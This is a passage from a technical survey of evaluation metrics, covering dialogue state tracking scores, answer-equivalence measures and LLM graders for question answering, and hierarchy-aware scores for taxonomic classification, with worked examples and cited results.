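Other researchers use similarity only to tolerate small errors. *Are LLMs All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?* (2023) uses fuzzy matching to ignore capitalization and minor typing errors. The 0.90 threshold in *AVERT* serves the same purpose, but it would reject "the gonville hotel" as a match for "gonville hotel" because their similarity score is 0.78.

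### The Cityroomz dialogue under every score

The table shows the scores for SOM-DST's prediction for the Cityroomz dialogue and for an imaginary tracker that records nothing. Dey and colleagues published SOM-DST's figures for JGA, slot accuracy, average goal accuracy and flexible goal accuracy. The other figures are calculated here from the formulas.

| Score | SOM-DST | Tracker that records nothing |
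|---|---|---|
| Joint goal accuracy | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Joint goal accuracy with fuzzy matching | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Flexible goal accuracy (λ = 0.5) | 46.3% | 33.8% |
| Relative slot accuracy | 60.5% | 0% |
| Average goal accuracy | 76.2% | 0% |
| Granular change accuracy | 76.9% | 0% |
| Slot F1, all turns pooled | 80.0% | 0% |
| Slot accuracy | 94.4% | 84.4% |

Under relative slot accuracy, the six turns score 0, 1, 4/6, 5/7, 5/8 and 5/8, which average 60.5%. The first turn scores 0 even though the tracker correctly recorded nothing, so a perfect tracker would score 83.3% on this dialogue.

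For granular change accuracy, the tracker made five correct changes, missed two (the hotel's area and stars) and added one it shouldn't have (All Saints Church). Precision is 5/6 and recall is 5/7. Because there are no wrong values, the label and value measures are equal, so the weights make no difference and the harmonic mean is 10/13, or 76.9%. Fuzzy matching doesn't change the score either, because every error is a missing or extra slot.

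The scores range from 33% to 94% because they differ in how often they count the same three disagreements and in what they divide by. The state accumulates, so the three disagreements produce ten mismatched slots over the six turns. Slot accuracy counts those ten as errors among 180 slot decisions, most of them about taxis, trains and restaurants that nobody mentioned. Only 30 of the 180 involve a slot that either side had filled, so without the empty slots a third of the decisions are wrong. JGA counts only the turns that contain a mismatch, which are four of the six. Granular change accuracy counts three disagreements and five correct changes.

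In the last column, the tracker that records nothing has a surprisingly high flexible goal accuracy of 33.8%, slightly more than SOM-DST's JGA, because it earns 0.39 when the user accepts the church and 0.63 when the user says goodbye. Every partial-credit score also marks the tracker down for at least one of the two reference labels that Dey and colleagues consider inconsistent, the hotel's area and the missing church.

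### The same name can mean different rules

Average goal accuracy has at least three definitions. The competition report describes excluding only slots that are empty in both the prediction and the reference, which would count the invented church and lower SOM-DST's score on Cityroomz from 76.2% to 72.6%. *A Zero-Shot Open-Vocabulary Pipeline for Dialogue Understanding* (2024) counts only slots whose values come up in the current turn, which raises the score to 86.7%.

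The definition of JGA varies between datasets. For Schema-Guided Dialogue, the state at each turn includes only the services in use at that turn, so an error about a hotel stops counting once the booking is complete. Under that rule, SOM-DST would also pass the turn where the Cityroomz user moves on to attractions, and its JGA would be 50%. Google's *Baseline Model and Evaluation Script for DSTC8 Schema Guided Dialogue State Tracking* tells users to turn off both this rule and fuzzy matching for MultiWOZ, so that results are comparable with earlier work.

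Mahdipour Aghabagher and Momtazi (2025), in *Hybrid Dialogue State Tracking for Persian Chatbots*, report a flexible goal accuracy of 1.00 and a joint goal accuracy (JGA) of 0.73. For flexible goal accuracy, they count a prediction as successful if it meets at least one of five criteria, such as detecting the user's intent. Their score shares its name with Dey and colleagues' score but has little else in common with it, and it has no decay parameter.

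### Where the ranking of trackers changes

The choice of score would matter little if every score ranked trackers the same way. Dey and colleagues compared four trackers on the 7,368 turns of the MultiWOZ 2.1 test set. The last column shows the share of turns that each tracker handled correctly, ignoring errors carried over from earlier turns.

| Tracker | JGA | Flexible, λ = 0.5 | Flexible, λ = 1 | Turns handled correctly |
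|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADE | 48.9% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 71.8% |
| Hi-DST | 49.2% | 67.7% | 73.9% | 80.1% |
| SOM-DST | 53.1% | 71.0% | 76.9% | 82.6% |
| TripPy | 53.3% | 68.7% | 74.1% | 79.7% |

TripPy has the highest JGA, by 14 turns, but SOM-DST scores highest at every positive λ that Dey and colleagues tried. TripPy scores higher than Hi-DST at λ = 1 but handles fewer turns correctly, so a large enough λ would reverse their order too. TRADE and Hi-DST differ by eight points on turns handled correctly, although their JGA is almost the same.

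Kim and colleagues found a larger reversal when they ran ten trackers themselves. TripPy came first on JGA with 61.3%, but eighth on relative slot accuracy and last on slot F1. This is probably because TripPy failed the fewest turns but averaged about 2.3 wrong slots in each failed turn, compared with 1.7 for SOM-DST. On these results, a developer who needs complete records would choose TripPy, but one whose assistant confirms each detail with the user might not.

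There is some reason to trust the lenient scores here. Flexible goal accuracy, relative slot accuracy and slot F1 all ranked SOM-DST above TripPy on the older, noisier MultiWOZ labels, and JGA does too on the corrected labels of MultiWOZ 2.4. This is only one pair of trackers, but the result is what we would expect if partial credit reduces the effect of bad labels.

The ranking of the 25 teams in the Schema-Guided Dialogue competition changed less between JGA and average goal accuracy. The winner led on both, and the teams in second and fourth place on JGA swapped places on average goal accuracy. Two teams further down had nearly the same JGA, 61.0%, but average goal accuracies of 84.3% and 90.5%. Among the six trackers that Aksu and Chen tested, SOM-DST came first on granular change accuracy and a tracker based on the T5 language model came first on relative slot accuracy.

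A change in ranking shows that two scores measure different things. It cannot show which of them is closer to what people care about.

### One small test against people

Dey and colleagues asked 11 evaluators to judge the tracker SOM-DST on 100 random conversations from the MultiWOZ 2.1 test set. For every turn, the evaluators saw what the user and the clerk had said, the reference state and the predicted state. They then scored each conversation 1 if they were satisfied with how the tracker had kept up with the user's intent throughout, and 0 otherwise. The Pearson correlation with these scores was 0.33 for JGA and 0.37 for flexible goal accuracy with λ = 0.5, which Dey and colleagues describe as "slightly better correlated".

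The difference between the two correlations, 0.33 for JGA and 0.37 for flexible goal accuracy, may be due to chance. With 100 conversations, the 95% interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.49 for JGA and from about 0.19 to 0.53 for flexible goal accuracy. Because both scores come from the same conversations, a proper test also needs the correlation between them, which the paper does not give. If that correlation were 0.9, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.04, as large as the difference itself. In a linear fit, JGA accounts for 11% of the variation in satisfaction and flexible goal accuracy for 14% (the squares of their correlations).

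The result is also limited because evaluators saw the reference states, errors included, and may have marked the tracker down wherever its output differed from them. The paper does not report how many people judged each conversation or how often they agreed. Because the test included only one tracker, it cannot show which score ranks trackers as people would. Dey and colleagues argue that slot accuracy and average goal accuracy overestimate performance, but they do not report how either score correlates with the evaluators' verdicts.

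Kim and colleagues say that relative slot accuracy has rewards and penalties that "fit human intuition", but they correlated it with other automatic scores, not with human judgments. Aksu and Chen did not test granular change accuracy against human judgments either. They checked whether it depends on two traits that they think should not matter: how late the mistakes fall and how unevenly they are spread. Its correlation with lateness was −0.05, compared with 0.08 for flexible goal accuracy, and both are close to zero. Its correlation with unevenness was 0.40, compared with 0.59. Granular change accuracy depends less on unevenness, but users may well care whether mistakes come all at once.

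It would be more informative to have people judge the states directly. In *Transforming Slot Schema Induction with Generative Dialogue State Inference* (2024), judges read each turn in context, without a reference. They decide whether the tracker's update leaves out anything essential and whether each slot-value pair is faithful to the conversation. Correlating partial-credit scores with such judgements across several trackers would show whether partial credit goes to the states people consider better.

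A good dialogue state is only one part of a good assistant. Kim, Galley and colleagues (2019) report in *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* that one team's assistant had the highest success rate with a simulated user, 88.8%, but another team's did best with real people, succeeding in 68.3% of conversations.

### GPT-4 as a judge of dialogue states

A language model that grades outputs can do so without reference states. Gu and Yang (2024), in *A Two-dimensional Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking Evaluation Method using GPT-4*, tried this with GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced. They used one prompt for accuracy and another for completeness. For accuracy, GPT-4 checks each pair that the tracker added at a turn against the conversation. For completeness, it looks for every value that the user raised or confirmed in the turn and checks whether the tracker recorded it.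 Simple rules then discard reported errors about slots that the tracker had already filled or that do not exist in the dataset. A turn passes if GPT-4 finds nothing incorrect or missing.

Gu and Yang tested the method on 100 MultiWOZ dialogues. To get many kinds of error, they used a tracker trained on only 1% of the training data. GPT-4's verdicts matched exact string comparison with the version 2.4 labels on 85.66% of turns, compared with 78.42% for a single prompt that asked for a direct verdict. Gu and Yang then checked by hand the turns where GPT-4 and string comparison disagreed. After this check, GPT-4 was right on 90.85% of turns and string comparison on 94.81%.

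String comparison was therefore more accurate than GPT-4, although Gu and Yang call the two comparable. If the sample was 732 turns, which fits all the published percentages, the two methods disagreed on 105 turns, and the human check found string comparison right on 67 of them and GPT-4 right on 38. Both accuracies are probably a little too high, because Gu and Yang assumed that both methods were correct whenever they agreed.

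The 38 cases include the kinds of error that critics of exact match complain about. String comparison rejected "slug and lettuce" because the label was "the slug and lettuce". In another dialogue, the user accepted a recommendation of All Saints Church, but neither the tracker nor the label recorded it, and only GPT-4 detected the omission. GPT-4 made different mistakes. It rejected a departure time of 17:15 because the user had said "after 17:15", and it rejected a request for a hotel with 0 stars on the grounds that no such hotel could exist. It also accepted "high" as a price range. The dataset allows only cheap, moderate and expensive, so a database search for "high" would find nothing.

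Gu and Yang also compared the tracker with a version trained on extra generated dialogues. GPT-4 gave both versions higher scores than string comparison did, but ranked them in the same order. Two trackers are too few to show that GPT-4 would rank a larger set correctly.

Later work uses such graders, but no newer test of this kind seems to have replaced Gu and Yang's. In *BALAR*, GPT-5-nano also decides which of the agent's recorded items correspond to those in the reference, and a language model wrote the reference values. Current models may well grade dialogue states better than GPT-4 Turbo did. Showing this would require repeating the comparison with human verdicts, with string comparison against corrected labels as the baseline to beat.

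## How often does exact match reject answers that people accept?

In tests on short-answer questions, people have accepted between just under a third and about 70% of the answers that exact match rejected, depending on the model and on how many reference answers each question has. Exact match works better for dialogue states, because many of their values come from fixed lists. When a model answers a question in its own words, the answer can be fully correct and still not match any reference answer.

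Exact match also rejects some correct answers that differ in meaning from the reference, because the list of accepted answers omits them. Most of the remedies below deal only with differences in wording.

### What counts as the same answer

*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) defines an output as equivalent to the reference answer if it could replace that answer. The output must contain at least the same relevant information, without adding anything misleading or much that is superfluous. This relation is asymmetric. For a question about which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" in place of "HIV/AIDS", but the reverse swap would lose information. Equivalence also depends on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary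 school teachers" if the question asks which types of teachers are retiring, but not if it asks who went on strike.

Bulian and colleagues collected 23,260 ratings of SQuAD outputs that matched no reference. Raters saw the question, the Wikipedia passage, the reference and the output. They first said whether the output was a completely different answer. If not, they said whether it would tell the person asking at least as much as the reference, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading. An output that passed both checks counted as equivalent. When several people rated the same reference and output, two randomly chosen ratings agreed 92% of the time.

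Raters judged 55% of the non-matching pairs to be equivalent. The table shows how this affects the accuracy of three models on SQuAD's development set, where each question has three reference answers on average. The last column is calculated from the exact-match and human figures.

| Model | Exact match | Token F1 | People | Exact-match rejections that people accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (2016) | 71.6% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 41% |
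| XLNet (2019) | 88.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% | 71% |
| Luke (2020) | 89.8% | 95.0% | 96.8% | 68% |

Exact match underrates BiDAF by about 12 points and XLNet and Luke by 7 or 8. But a rejection is a much less reliable sign of error for the better models. Most of the BiDAF answers that exact match rejected were wrong, while about 70% of the rejected answers from XLNet and Luke were right. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, so differences in wording account for a larger share of the rejections.

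The errors also affect the comparison between models. Under exact match, Luke leads XLNet by 1.2 points, and each score has a confidence interval of about ±0.3 points. Under the human ratings, Luke leads by 0.1 points, well within the margin of error. Most of Luke's lead under exact match therefore came from choosing the same words as the annotators.

### How each remedy compares two answers

Token F1 counts shared words, so it is zero if the two answers share none. BERTScore instead measures how similar their words are. A language model such as BERT turns each word of both answers into a vector, a list of numbers that also depends on the neighbouring words. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. BERTScore finds each output word's highest similarity to any reference word and averages these to get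 precision. Recall is the same average over the reference words, and the score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Suppose the reference is "car park" and the output is "parking lot". Let the word similarities, invented for this example, be 0.6 for car and parking, 0.5 for car and lot, 0.8 for park and parking, and 0.7 for park and lot. Precision averages the highest similarity for each output word, giving (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75. Recall does the same for each reference word, giving (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.70. BERTScore is 0.72, while token F1 is 0.

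A bi-encoder turns each whole answer into one vector, called a sentence embedding, and takes the cosine between the two vectors. Evaluators can compute the reference vectors once and reuse them for every model they test, which almost halves the running time. The drawback is that the bi-encoder processes each answer separately and compares only the vectors.

A cross-encoder joins the two answers with a separator and processes them as a single text, so the network can relate every word in one answer to every word in the other before it produces a similarity score. This is slower because nothing can be computed in advance. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021) proposed a cross-encoder called SAS. It was trained on people's similarity ratings of ordinary sentence pairs, not on answers to questions.

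None of these measures uses the question. Bulian and colleagues trained a classifier, BEM, on 9,090 human ratings. It takes the output, the reference and the question, and estimates the probability that raters would call the answers equivalent. Adding the question raised its accuracy on XLNet's outputs from 89.3% to 90.7%, but adding the passage as well lowered it to 89.5%, possibly because too few training examples depended on the passage.

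A language-model grader needs no special training. An evaluator prompts a general-purpose model with the question, the reference answer and the output, sometimes adding a few graded examples, and asks whether the output is correct.

*Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus, 2022) includes an example in which these scores differ widely for one answer. The question is whether the NFL or the Premier League makes more money, the reference is "National Football League", and the output is "the NFL". Exact match and token F1 give 0, BERTScore 0.43, the bi-encoder 0.50 and the cross-encoder 0.90. An evaluator who uses a similarity score to accept or reject answers has to choose a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would reject this correct answer under BERTScore and only just accept it under the bi-encoder.

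Bulian and colleagues compared such verdicts with human ratings on 5,831 non-matching pairs. Exact match agreed with the raters on 54.7% of them, because it rejects every non-matching pair and the raters rejected 54.7%. With a threshold of 0.5, BERTScore agreed on 70.3% and token F1 on 76.0%. Tuning the threshold on the training data raised token F1 to 82.9%, so the poorly chosen threshold accounted for much of its gap to BEM, which reached 89.7%. BEM had an advantage in this test because it was trained on the same kind of ratings of the same kind of question, but it also agreed with the researchers' judgement on 87% of 300 non-matching outputs from a system that answers real Google queries.

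However, BEM does not completely fix model comparisons. Its accuracy figures for the three SQuAD models are all within 1.4 points of the human figures, but Luke still leads XLNet by 1.0 points under BEM, nearly as much as under exact match.

### Answers with no words in common

Risch and colleagues compared the measures with human judgements on three collections of answer pairs. People labelled each pair 0 if the answers were dissimilar, 1 if they were similar but one was less detailed, and 2 if they meant the same. In SQuAD and its German counterpart, GermanQuAD, each pair contains two human answers to the same question. Two of the researchers labelled each of these pairs, and a third broke ties. In NQ-open, which uses real Google queries, each pair contains a reference answer and a model's output. Its labels come from an earlier competition in which people judged whether the output was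 correct.

The table gives Pearson correlations with the labels, separately for pairs that share no words and pairs that share some.

| | SQuAD, none | SQuAD, some | German, none | German, some | NQ-open, none | NQ-open, some |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 566 | 376 | 137 | 288 | 3,118 | 540 |
| One annotator with the other | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Token F1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.37 |
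| BERTScore, general model | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore, similarity-trained model | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Bi-encoder | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Cross-encoder | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

When the answers share some words, most of the semantic measures are only a little better than token F1, and BERTScore with a general-purpose model is sometimes worse. The semantic measures help most when the answers share no words, where token F1 is always 0. The cross-encoder has the highest correlation in every column.

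On pairs with some shared words, the cross-encoder's scores also correlate more strongly with the majority label than the two annotators' labels correlate with each other. This comparison favours the cross-encoder, because the human baseline includes both annotators' individual errors.

The results are weakest on NQ-open, which is the closest of the three to real evaluation because it contains model outputs. The correlation there is 0.31, which accounts for about 10% of the variation in the labels. One reason it is low is that the labels record whether an output is true, and similarity to one reference only partly predicts that.

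The cross-encoder's lead also depends on the choice of correlation coefficient. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus removed duplicates and corrected some NQ-open labels, then calculated rank correlations. On SQuAD pairs without shared words, the Spearman correlation was 0.39 for the similarity-trained BERTScore, 0.37 for the bi-encoder and 0.36 for the cross-encoder. The order was the same on NQ-open, with all three between 0.20 and 0.23. The cross-encoder kept its lead on the German pairs and on pairs with shared words. So the three performed similarly on English answers with no words in common, the case that motivated these measures.

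Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus also cite the human review by Min and colleagues (2021) behind the NQ-open labels. Reviewers judged just under a third of the outputs that matched no reference to be correct. That share is lower than those for SQuAD, probably because the models had to find the relevant text themselves and were wrong more often.

### When chat models answer the questions

The models in these early tests mostly copied text from a passage, so their answers tended to look like the references, whereas chat models write answers in their own words. Kamalloo and colleagues drew attention to the problem in a 2023 paper on open-domain question answering in the era of large language models, and proposed using language models as graders. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, extended this work to eight answering models and four reading-comprehension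 datasets that are normally scored with exact match and token F1.

The human comparison used 161 questions, left from a sample of 200 after 39 were discarded because their reference answers were wrong. Eight answers to each question gave 1,288 outputs, and one of two authors marked each output correct or incorrect. The average Pearson correlation with these marks was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for token F1 with a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raised the correlation for token F1 only to 0.45. When language models graded the outputs, the correlation was 0.65 for Mistral 7B, 0.75 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.85 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

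Exact match can have a correlation as low as 0.22 without ever accepting a wrong answer. If it accepts a share e of the outputs, people accept a larger share p, and everything it accepts is correct, then its correlation with the human marks is

√(e(1 − p) / (p(1 − e))).

With p = 0.80 and e = 0.16, this gives 0.22. If exact match accepted 90% of the correct answers (e = 0.72), the correlation would be 0.80. A low correlation may therefore mean only that exact match misses most correct answers. In Ho and colleagues' sample, none of Llama 3.1 70B's answers matched a reference exactly, so the correlation for that model is undefined and the average covers the other seven models. The reference was often a bare number such as 93.5 when the output was "93.5%".

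The effect on rankings is large. The table shows results on about 1,000 questions from DROP, a dataset that requires counting and arithmetic. Exact matches count as correct, and Qwen 2.5 72B grades the other outputs.

| Model | Exact match | Token F1 | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.2% | 50.8% | 83.3% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 13.9% | 25.6% | 78.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 45.6% | 56.0% | 75.3% |
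| Gemma 2 9B | 40.4% | 49.2% | 70.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.1% | 8.8% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 45.1% | 58.8% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.1% | 27.1% | 48.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.6% | 11.3% | 40.9% |

Gemma 2 27B ranks first under exact match but third under the grader. Qwen 2 72B rises from sixth to second, and Mixtral from last to fifth. The two Llama models are almost level under exact match but 24 points apart under the grader. Exact match here measures how briefly a model answers at least as much as whether it is right.

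The other two graders put the eight models in the same order on DROP, although their percentages differ, and such differences can be large. On Quoref, another of the four datasets, exact match or Llama 3.3 accepted 80.5% of Mistral 7B's answers, while exact match or Qwen 2.5 accepted 57.9%. An evaluator can therefore be more confident in the ranking than in any model's percentage. The human marks support the new ranking only indirectly, since they test the graders' verdicts on single answers.

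The prompt mattered less than the choice of grader. Removing the passage from Qwen 2.5's prompt raised its correlation from 0.85 to 0.91, and removing the graded examples raised it to 0.88. Agreement also varied with the type of answer. For Qwen 2.5, it was 0.90 on 336 numerical answers but 0.35 on 72 answers about people's jobs. For example, when the reference was "actor" and the output listed five occupations, the human annotator marked the output wrong but the grader accepted it. Bulian and colleagues' definition doesn't clearly settle this case either, because it forbids extra information only if it is misleading or excessive.

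### How much the reference helps a grader

A grader without a reference answer has to know the correct answer itself, rather than just decide whether two answers match. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much a reference helps on hard school-competition mathematics, where software can check answers by rule. They compared graders with the rule-based check using Scott's π, which corrects agreement for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. Qwen3 1.7B, about 400 times smaller, scored 0.97 with it.

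Rule-based software already handles these mathematics answers well, so Chandak and colleagues also tested questions with answers in ordinary language. They removed the options from questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two multiple-choice tests of specialist knowledge. People then compared each output with the reference answer, using web search and calculators. The comparison covers 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that two annotators considered specific enough to have a single correct answer. The larger recent language models used as graders agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3 models came close.

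The alternative method in this study was multiple choice, not exact match. On the mathematics questions, multiple-choice results agreed poorly with whether the model could produce the answer itself (π = 0.26), mostly because it could pick the right option without being able to produce the answer. Changing the method also changed the rankings. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably, while several of OpenAI's GPT models rose. Rankings stayed stable when the researchers changed the grader, as they did on DROP.

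The filter removed more than half of the original questions, often because they made sense only with their answer options, and the remaining questions skewed towards science and mathematics. The near-human agreement applies to questions with one correct answer, which are the easiest to grade against a reference answer.

Work from 2026 suggests that grading answers with a language model has become routine. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) extract letters and numbers with text patterns, using GPT-4o-mini as a fallback and to grade free-form answers. People reviewed 1,280 results and agreed with 98.7% of them. Most of the reviewed results were answers from the lowest-scoring runs that the system had marked wrong or could not read. The review is therefore good evidence that the system rarely rejects correct answers,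 but weaker evidence about how often it accepts wrong ones.

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a report on an open European language model, cites a similar comparison as the reason for choosing a grader over text patterns. A human annotator marked 1,200 outputs from three models on four benchmarks, and the team correlated those marks with each method's scores. The answers are letters on three of the benchmarks and numbers on the fourth, but the software still has to find them in the rest of the model's output.

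### Correct answers missing from the list

Even a perfect judge of equivalence would reject a correct answer that means something different from every reference. *A2SEARCH* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) estimated how common such answers are. Five models with a search tool answered each of 49,938 training questions 16 times. A language model removed answers that meant the same as the reference, and four others then checked whether the search results supported the remaining answers. The procedure found at least one supported alternative for 19.0% of the questions, and for 27.6% of MuSiQue questions, which require several steps of reasoning.

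These shares depend on the judgement of language models and on which answers the five models found. But they suggest that better matching alone cannot remove all the false rejections. The rest require a longer list of references, which also helps measures that compare words. XLNet's token F1 on SQuAD was 86.6% when Bulian and colleagues used one reference per question, and 94.2% when they used all of them. BEM's figure rose less, from 92.1% to 96.0%, because it had already accepted some of the rewordings that the extra references supplied.

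Zhang and colleagues also changed the score so that a model can give several answers. The new score works like token F1 but compares whole answers instead of words, so a model that gives only one of two valid answers gets partial credit of 0.67. Each answer still has to match exactly to count.

### A better verdict or a graded score

Nearly all of this evidence concerns a yes-or-no decision. BEM and the graders change some zeros to ones, but the final score is still a count of correct answers. This doesn't establish whether an answer can deserve 0.5, and neither does a similarity score between 0 and 1. The bi-encoder gives "the NFL" a score of 0.50, but that does not mean the answer is half right. Risch and colleagues give an example where a middle score makes sense. For a question about the number of plant species in the Amazon, the reference is "40,000" and the output is "tens of thousands".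 Their cross-encoder gives 0.55, and the human label is halfway up the scale.

Bulian and colleagues found a similar mix of equivalent and non-equivalent answers at every token F1 level above 0. Although token F1 is a graded score, an output with an F1 of 0.6 was about as likely to be acceptable as one with 0.3.

People may also find degrees of correctness harder to judge than equivalence. Bulian and colleagues' raters, who judged equivalence, had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 (this measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect). Risch and colleagues' annotators, who chose from three labels, had correlations of 0.57 to 0.68 with each other. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different statistics and different sets of answers.

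Some graders have a category for partly correct answers without giving partial credit. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort answers to 6,000 specialist questions into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in the four categories, accuracy is c/(c + p + i + a), and the benchmark's main score is

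100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

A partially correct answer adds nothing under either formula, but unlike an incorrect answer, it subtracts nothing from the main score. A model with 40 correct, 20 partially correct and 40 incorrect answers has a main score of 0. If the grader marked the 20 partially correct answers as incorrect, the main score would fall to −20 and accuracy would stay at 40%. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini as the grader because it agreed with human grading better than three other models did. Its decisions about whether an answer is partially correct or incorrect matter most, because they can change the main score without changing accuracy.

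*M3Exam* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit. The benchmark has 5,150 questions about long conversations that include images and documents. For many questions, the reference is an ordered list that begins with the preferred answer and continues with less specific ones. Graded exact match finds the first entry that is identical to the output after light clean-up, and gives the output a score of 2^(−i), where i is the number of entries above the match. The preferred answer earns 1, the next 0.5 and the one after that 0.25. An output that matches no entry gets 0.

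This turns exact match into a graded score without a language model, but the credit depends entirely on how someone ordered the list. One list for a date question contains "2023-10-10", "October 10, 2023" and "Oct 10 2023", which earn 1, 0.5 and 0.25 even though they are the same date. "10 October 2023" is not on the list, so it earns 0, the same as a date in the wrong year. The method penalizes a difference in format here as if it were a loss of detail, and like exact match, it still rejects correct answers whose wording nobody listed.

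Huang and colleagues also use a language-model grader that gives marks of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. To test it, they took 50 correct and 50 incorrect outputs for each of three kinds of question and counted marks of 0.75 or 1 as correct. The grader agreed with people on 97% of the text questions, 100% of the image questions and 98% of the PDF questions. This is good evidence that the grader can separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, but not that its intermediate marks are accurate, because changing every 0.25 and 0.5 to 0 would have given the same results.

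To show that partial credit helps, people would have to rate partly correct answers on their own scale. A useful score would rank those answers in the same order as the raters did, with fully correct and completely wrong answers excluded. Averaging several graded scores does not replace this test. M3Exam's overall score combines token F1 with a grader's mark, but on its questions about a single conversation session, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro has the highest token F1 of nine models, at 0.56, and the lowest mark from the grader, at 0.29.

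## Can a category tree tell a near miss from a bad mistake?

A category tree can show how far a wrong name is from the right one. If one model calls a treefrog a toad and another calls it a mouse, exact match gives both 0, while a tree-based score gives the first a higher score. But the usual tree-based scores can rank a false answer above a vague true one, and distance in a tree is only a rough guide to how bad a mistake is. No published study seems to have compared these scores with people's ratings of model answers.

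With hierarchy-aware scores, an output's credit depends on how much of its path through the category tree it shares with the reference. These scores need a taxonomy, and taxonomies already exist for species, diseases and many everyday objects.

### Scoring the shared path

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains several of these scores with a photograph of a green treefrog, *Dryophytes cinereus*. The root of the tree is at depth 0, the phylum Chordata at 1, the class Amphibia at 2, the order Anura (frogs and toads) at 3, the family Hylidae at 4, the genus *Dryophytes* at 5 and the species at 6.

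The ancestor set of a category contains the category itself and everything above it, including the root. The green treefrog's set has seven members and Amphibia's has three. If A(o) is the output's ancestor set and A(r) is the reference's, then

Hierarchical precision (hP) = |A(o) ∩ A(r)| / |A(o)|

Hierarchical recall (hR) = |A(o) ∩ A(r)| / |A(r)|.

Precision falls when the output contains something false, and recall falls when it leaves out part of the reference's path. Hierarchical F1 (hF) is their harmonic mean, so it works like token F1 with categories in place of words. In *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025) score a whole test set by averaging precision and recall over the outputs and then combining the two averages. They credit this kind of precision and recall to a 2006 paper by Kiritchenko and colleagues on sorting texts into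 categories.

Wu-Palmer similarity uses the lowest common ancestor, the most specific category that contains both the output and the reference. If d is depth and ℓ is the lowest common ancestor, then

Wu-Palmer = 2d(ℓ) / (d(o) + d(r)).

The ancestor set of a category c has d(c) + 1 members, so the hierarchical F1 of a single output is 2(d(ℓ) + 1)/(d(o) + d(r) + 2). This differs from Wu-Palmer only in counting the root.

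Lin similarity replaces depth with rarity. A category whose subtree holds n of the tree's N categories has an information content of IC = −log(n/N), and

Lin = 2IC(ℓ) / (IC(o) + IC(r)).

Two animals that share only a huge phylum therefore score close to zero. Mistake severity is an even simpler measure that counts the steps up from the reference to the lowest common ancestor, d(r) − d(ℓ), so a higher number means a worse mistake.

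The table applies these formulas to six answers. For Lin similarity, Rayeed and colleagues use round numbers: 900,000 categories in total, half of them under Chordata, 7,500 under Anura and 30 under *Dryophytes*. The figure for Amphibia assumes 9,000 categories.

| Answer | hP | hR | hF | Wu-Palmer | Lin | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green treefrog (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
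| *Dryophytes* (right genus, no species) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Barking treefrog (wrong species, right genus) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Amphibia (right class, nothing more) | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 |
| American toad (wrong family, right order) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 3 |
| House mouse (wrong class) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 5 |

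### A false answer can beat a true one

The false answer "barking treefrog" scores higher than the true answer "amphibian" on both hierarchical F1 (0.86 versus 0.60) and Wu-Palmer (0.83 versus 0.50). It also scores higher than the family name Hylidae, which is true and fairly specific but gets only 0.83 and 0.80. Severity ranks "amphibian" below the toad as well.

This order may suit a reader who wants a rough idea of what the animal looks like, but it is bad for an ecologist who records sightings, because a wrong species name creates a false record and "amphibian" does not. Precision and recall measure falsehood and vagueness separately. "Amphibian" is true but vague, so it has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.43. "Barking treefrog" has a precision of 0.86 because part of the answer is false. An evaluator needs both numbers, because a model that answered "bird" for every bird would have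 perfect precision.

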